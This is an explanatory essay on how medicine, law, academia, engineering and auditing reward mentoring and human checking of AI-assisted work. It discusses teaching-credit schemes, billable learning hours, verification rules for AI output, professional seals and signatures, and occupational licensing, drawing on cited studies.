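Doctors in American hospitals don't earn relative value units by teaching, so many teaching hospitals have created a parallel measure, the *educational value unit*. Doctors earn these units for activities such as giving lectures, and their departments consider them in setting pay or in annual reviews. At least 40 American academic medical centres have used such a system, according to *A Review on the Use of the Educational Value Unit (EVU)* (Husain, Chen and Lelli, 2023).

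The University of Michigan's emergency department introduced a credit system for teaching in July 2013. A doctor earned ten hours of credit for preparing and giving a new one-hour lecture, one for each hour she attended a teaching conference, and one for each month in which she completed at least one evaluation of a trainee. The department expected at least 30 hours a year. House, Santen and colleagues compared the average credit of 50 doctors in the years before and after the change in *Implementation of an Education Value Unit (EVU) System to Recognize Faculty Contributions* (2015).

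| Activity | Hours credited before | Hours credited after |
|---|---|---|
| Leading teaching sessions | 56.9 | 58.5 |
| Attending teaching conferences | 22.7 | 34.5 |
| Completing evaluations of trainees | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Interviewing applicants | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Total | 94.4 | 109.8 |

Conference attendance accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The amount of teaching doctors led hardly changed, although giving a new lecture earned far more credit than spending an hour in the audience. House and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have found the extra preparation worthwhile.

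The bonus for teaching was at most about 1% of salary, so money was probably not the main incentive. The head of the department also discussed each doctor's total at the doctor's annual review, and everyone could see monthly attendance figures. The study had no comparison group, and 84% of the doctors would have met the 30-hour target before it was introduced.

Focused mentoring sessions could earn credit as teaching, but the department put other mentoring in a separate category. Doctors reported this other mentoring themselves, and it shared a ten-hour limit with committee work and teaching elsewhere. House and colleagues left the category out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether mentoring increased.

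A stronger scheme at East Carolina University had a larger effect (Alford, Schiller and Patterson, 2026, *Improving Faculty Performance in Providing Written Feedback to Learners*). An emergency department there set targets for written assessments of trainees, gave each doctor a dashboard showing her progress, and then tied bonuses to the targets. Over four years, the share of residents' shifts with a written assessment rose from 28% to 76%. The improvement was small in the year the department introduced the bonus rule, and larger after some doctors had lost their bonuses.

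Alford and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the feedback. But the committee that judges residents' progress reported receiving many more useful assessments, which suggests that doctors weren't just filling in forms.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Educational Relative Value Units as a Measure of Academic Productivity* (Beck Dallaghan, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 papers on systems that give doctors credit for educational work. Only 18 had data on how much of this work doctors did, and 12 of those reported an increase. Some of the increase was in publications and grants, which many of the systems also rewarded. Only three papers looked at what learners thought of the teaching, and none had data on whether the credit helped anyone win promotion.

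Cornes, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Education Research*, describe how a neurology department at the University of California, San Francisco, paid doctors for teaching. The department chose teaching that students and residents need to graduate and that reduces doctors' income from patients, then set the rates to reflect the lost income. In theory this is the right price, because it removes the financial reason to see another patient instead. But if AI doubles the number of patients a doctor can see in an hour, the department has to double the rate to match the lost income.

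### A law firm's allowance for learning

Law firms usually require junior lawyers to bill a minimum number of hours to clients each year. The American firm Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates meet up to 400 of their required 1,900 hours by training and experimenting with AI (Karabin, 2025, *Two Big Law firms unveil AI-specific training for first-year associates*). JD Journal (2025) reports that clients don't pay for these hours, but the firm treats them as billable when it evaluates associates.

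Garicano quotes $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate, which makes 400 hours worth $160,000 to $240,000. The real cost is lower if clients wouldn't have bought all that time, which is increasingly likely as AI takes over junior work. The firm has since extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*.

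The firm also runs a competition in which 25 teams of juniors build AI tools for legal work. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said the firm put this work "on the same page as all the other work" by making it fully billable (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

The allowance credits associates for learning but gives no matching credit to the partners who teach them. The programme includes "mentoring circles" in which associates discuss how they have used AI. But a partner who spends an hour explaining why an AI-drafted clause would fail in court still loses an hour she could have billed. The firm has not published evidence that associates become better lawyers.

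Jordan Teague, a founding partner of another firm, wants to credit the teachers too, by counting mentoring time in partners' performance targets and pay. In Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026), Teague argues that firms neglected teaching even before AI, but this was hidden because junior lawyers learned by drafting.

### Changing what universities count

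Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and where. The 2012 *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) asks universities not to judge a person's work by a journal's *impact factor*, which measures how often other papers cite the journal's articles. It also asks them to consider datasets, software and influence on policy. These changes would reward a wider range of products, but not necessarily time spent helping a struggling student.

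The later Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment (2022) goes further. Organisations that signed it promised to recognise diverse contributions and to rely mainly on expert judgement instead of counts. Most of them belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which helps them carry out their commitments. By early 2026 the agreement had 921 signatories, according to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on*.

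SwissCore describes an independent report for the European Commission that examined 263 of the signatories' action plans. Most plans specifically addressed diverse contributions, but only about one in six gave details on avoiding university rankings. Many institutions were waiting for a government or funder to change its own rules. The report describes progress but doesn't test whether anyone now spends more time mentoring or reviewing.

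Many promotion rules already mention mentoring. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) analysed 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. With the sample weighted to represent the world's researchers, 75% of policies mentioned mentoring, 93% teaching and 97% research output.

But a committee can mention mentoring and still give it almost no weight. SwissCore also reports that in a CoARA group's survey, publications, grants and citations still counted most, while mentoring and peer review remained undervalued. To change this, a university has to do more than add a line to its policy, for example by refusing to promote a productive researcher whose students consistently receive no help.

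### Can a measure of mentoring resist gaming?

Once a department rewards a measure, people can improve their numbers without doing more of the work it represents. At Michigan, a doctor could have met the minimum for evaluations by writing one sentence about one trainee in each of ten months, and could have earned conference credit by sitting in the room and answering email. House and colleagues report no such behaviour, but their data couldn't have shown it. Beck Dallaghan and colleagues warn that prompt but perfunctory evaluations are of little use.

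Trainees know whether they received real help. A CoARA working group therefore suggests including mentees' opinions when institutions assess researchers (Experiments in Assessment WG's *Mentee evaluation*). But a student who needs a reference from her supervisor has a strong reason to be generous, so an institution would probably learn more by asking former students several years later.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suggest judging mentors by what their trainees go on to do, including their independent papers and the jobs they get. These outcomes are harder to inflate than a count of joint papers, especially when AI can write much of a paper. But they take years to observe, and a professor can improve her record by accepting only students who hardly need her. Letters from former trainees, which Heidari and Mohseni also recommend, could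 help a committee notice this.

### Supervised practice before a licence

American residents in general surgery must take part in at least 850 major operations during their training. Federal rules require doctors to interpret 240 mammograms under supervision before reading them independently, and then 960 every two years. This ongoing minimum protects against deskilling as well as inexperience.

Requiring doctors to complete a residency sets a minimum standard but still leaves large differences in quality above it. *Evaluating Obstetrical Residency Programs Using Patient Outcomes* (Asch, Nicholson and colleagues, 2009) compared obstetricians who had completed residencies in different programmes. About 13.6% of women had major complications if their doctor came from the worst fifth of programmes, compared with 10.3% for the best fifth. Differences in the doctors' exam scores explained little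 of this gap.

Minimum case numbers may also become less informative. If AI marks the suspicious area before a trainee looks at a mammogram, she can count the case without having searched for the tumour herself. The federal minimums date from the 1990s and don't distinguish between these cases and ones she searched unaided. A more useful minimum would require that, in some cases, she record her opinion before seeing the AI's.

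The other limit is money. Hospitals can offer residencies partly because Medicare, the American government's insurance for older people, helps pay for them. Legal training in America has no equivalent funding. In most states, a graduate can practise as soon as she passes the bar exam and meets a few other conditions, and firms don't have to train anyone. If states required two years of supervised practice, graduates would still need firms willing to employ them. A requirement without funding could therefore reduce the number of new lawyers instead of improving their training.

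Changes that regulators explicitly attribute to AI are easier to find in rules on what lawyers must check than in requirements for supervised practice.

### Does a signature secure real checking?

Lawyers and engineers can lose money or their licences over work that other people or machines did for them. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers remain responsible for what they submit, and must check AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies and make sure staff know how to use AI properly.

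States have since added more detail. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. The first draft of California's proposed rule would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

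After public comments, the bar narrowed that duty. The June draft in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks lawyers to use professional judgement about what they put into AI systems and what they get out, and would still require them to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. The narrower duty is more realistic, since a lawyer who has to verify every line of a summary saves little time by using AI. But it protects checking less well, because a disciplinary panel will struggle to prove poor judgement, while it can easily establish that a case doesn't exist.

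Liability hasn't stopped careless filings. The State Bar says that lawyers' existing duties apply to AI. It cites the fake legal authorities that keep appearing in court documents as a reason to clarify those duties.

An invented example shows why. A lawyer would need three hours, worth $900, to check a brief properly. If she skips the check, there is a 2% chance that the brief contains a fake citation and someone notices. A $5,000 fine would then cost her only $100 on average. If she cared only about money, she would check only if getting caught would cost her more than $45,000, including lost clients and damage to her reputation. Most lawyers also care about being right, but the penalty has to deter those who don't.

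Engineers have an older and more personal form of liability. A licensed engineer in the United States puts her own seal on drawings and reports, and may seal only work she prepared or directly controlled. Unlike Deloitte's letters about its invented references, the seal identifies someone who has to answer for the work.

In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change in how the walkways hung from the ceiling had doubled the load on a crucial connection. The engineering firm had approved drawings showing the change but hadn't calculated whether the connection could hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers, including the one who had sealed the structural drawings. The Missouri authorities could hold him responsible because of his seal, but the requirement to seal the drawings hadn't ensured that anyone did the calculation.

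Auditing provides better evidence on whether personal signatures change behaviour. In 2009, Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in her own name. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that several measures of audit quality improved afterwards and that fees rose, which is consistent with partners checking more. In 2017, the United States began requiring firms to disclose the partner's name, but did not require her to sign. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that audits improved there. Signing may make partners more careful than being named does, or the British improvement may have had other causes, such as the financial crisis.

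AI strains this system because it lets one person sign more work. An engineer who used to seal three reports a month might now seal thirty, with the same licence at risk. Regulators could inspect a random sample of sealed reports and ask her to explain the assumptions, so she might have to answer for her checking even if no structure fails.

### Learning to work without AI first

Heidari and Mohseni, of Carnegie Mellon University, published a framework in October 2026 that sets an order for using AI in scientific training. They assume that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still apply as models improve. Even then, they think science should maintain people's shared understanding of the world, so a community should delegate a task only if its members can still understand, defend and challenge the results, and will keep the skills to do so.

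Under the framework, new researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill, including reading the main literature, choosing and carrying out methods, interpreting results and developing an argument. They can use AI more freely once senior colleagues judge them competent. A supervisor may allow AI earlier for work that teaches less, such as polishing prose.

The threshold is competence, whereas surgery sets a minimum number of operations. A competence threshold should suit people who learn at different speeds, but a count of operations is easier for an outsider to verify. A supervisor who needs results quickly could declare her student competent too early, and one who dislikes AI could refuse to do so for years.

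Nobody can see whether a student used AI at home, so Heidari and Mohseni want programmes to test students through oral defences, live data analysis and critiques of unfamiliar work. Students who had learned the skills with AI's help would also pass, which is sensible because the aim is to preserve the skill. The two researchers followed a similar order themselves, with Heidari writing the outline and first draft without AI and later having Claude draft several sections from her points.

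The framework is a proposal, and nobody has measured its effects. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers supports the idea behind it but didn't follow anyone through months of training. LLVM, an open-source project, bans AI in its beginner tasks based on the same reasoning.

A department could also harm its own students if it were the only one to adopt the framework. If its students publish one paper while they learn, and students elsewhere publish three with AI, an employer who counts papers will hire the students from elsewhere. Heidari and Mohseni recognise this problem and want universities to judge researchers on a few works they choose themselves, count mentoring in promotions and let grants pay for it. Without such changes, students would have good reason to break the rule.

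### Do professions defend a duty or an income?

A profession that says people must check AI's work is also arguing for its members' jobs. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations constantly compete in workplaces, public opinion and law for *jurisdiction*, the recognised right to control a kind of work. If a profession can't keep all of the work, it may settle for supervising whoever does it, as doctors long did with nurses. A rule that a lawyer must review everything an AI system writes would give lawyers a similar supervisory role.

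Economists have tested whether customers benefit when the law reserves work for licence holders. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new American Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter dentist licensing didn't have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more there.

Some states let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, prescribe controlled drugs, while others reserved this for doctors. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the rules reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though these are crude measures of a check-up's quality.

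But licensing has sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, so there was more to gain from a basic standard than there is from a harder exam for today's dentists.

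Professionals can fairly reply that these studies measure benefits to today's patients. Much of the value of training a successor or writing a safety standard goes to people who aren't yet customers, so a study of prices and health outcomes could miss it. Higher fees can also subsidize this work, but dentists aren't required to spend the extra income on teaching. If the public is to accept higher prices for the sake of mentoring, requiring or funding the mentoring directly would be safer.

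A rule can also serve both a profession's duty and its income, so asking about the profession's motives doesn't help much. It is more useful to ask whether the rule protects the task or only decides who may perform it. To tell the difference, it helps to check whether a member would break the rule by neglecting the work and whether an outsider would break it by doing the work well.

| Rule | Does a member who neglects the work break it? | Does an outsider who does it well break it? |
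|---|---|---|
| Someone must verify every citation before a brief goes to court | Yes | No |
| A lawyer must verify the citations personally | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers may seal only work they directly controlled | Yes | Yes |
| Only licensed engineers may seal reports | No | Yes |
| Only doctors may prescribe certain drugs | No | Yes |

Requiring someone to verify every citation protects that task, whoever does it. Allowing only doctors to prescribe certain drugs does nothing by itself to make them prescribe carefully, so other rules must do that.

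Rules that govern both the work and who may do it are harder to judge. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) gives an example in its title. Paralegals can confirm that a case exists just as well as lawyers can, and for less money, but deciding whether the case supports the argument usually takes legal training. A court could plant both kinds of error in a set of briefs, give the same briefs to lawyers and paralegals, and count how many errors of each kind the two groups find. It could then require lawyers only for the checks they do better.
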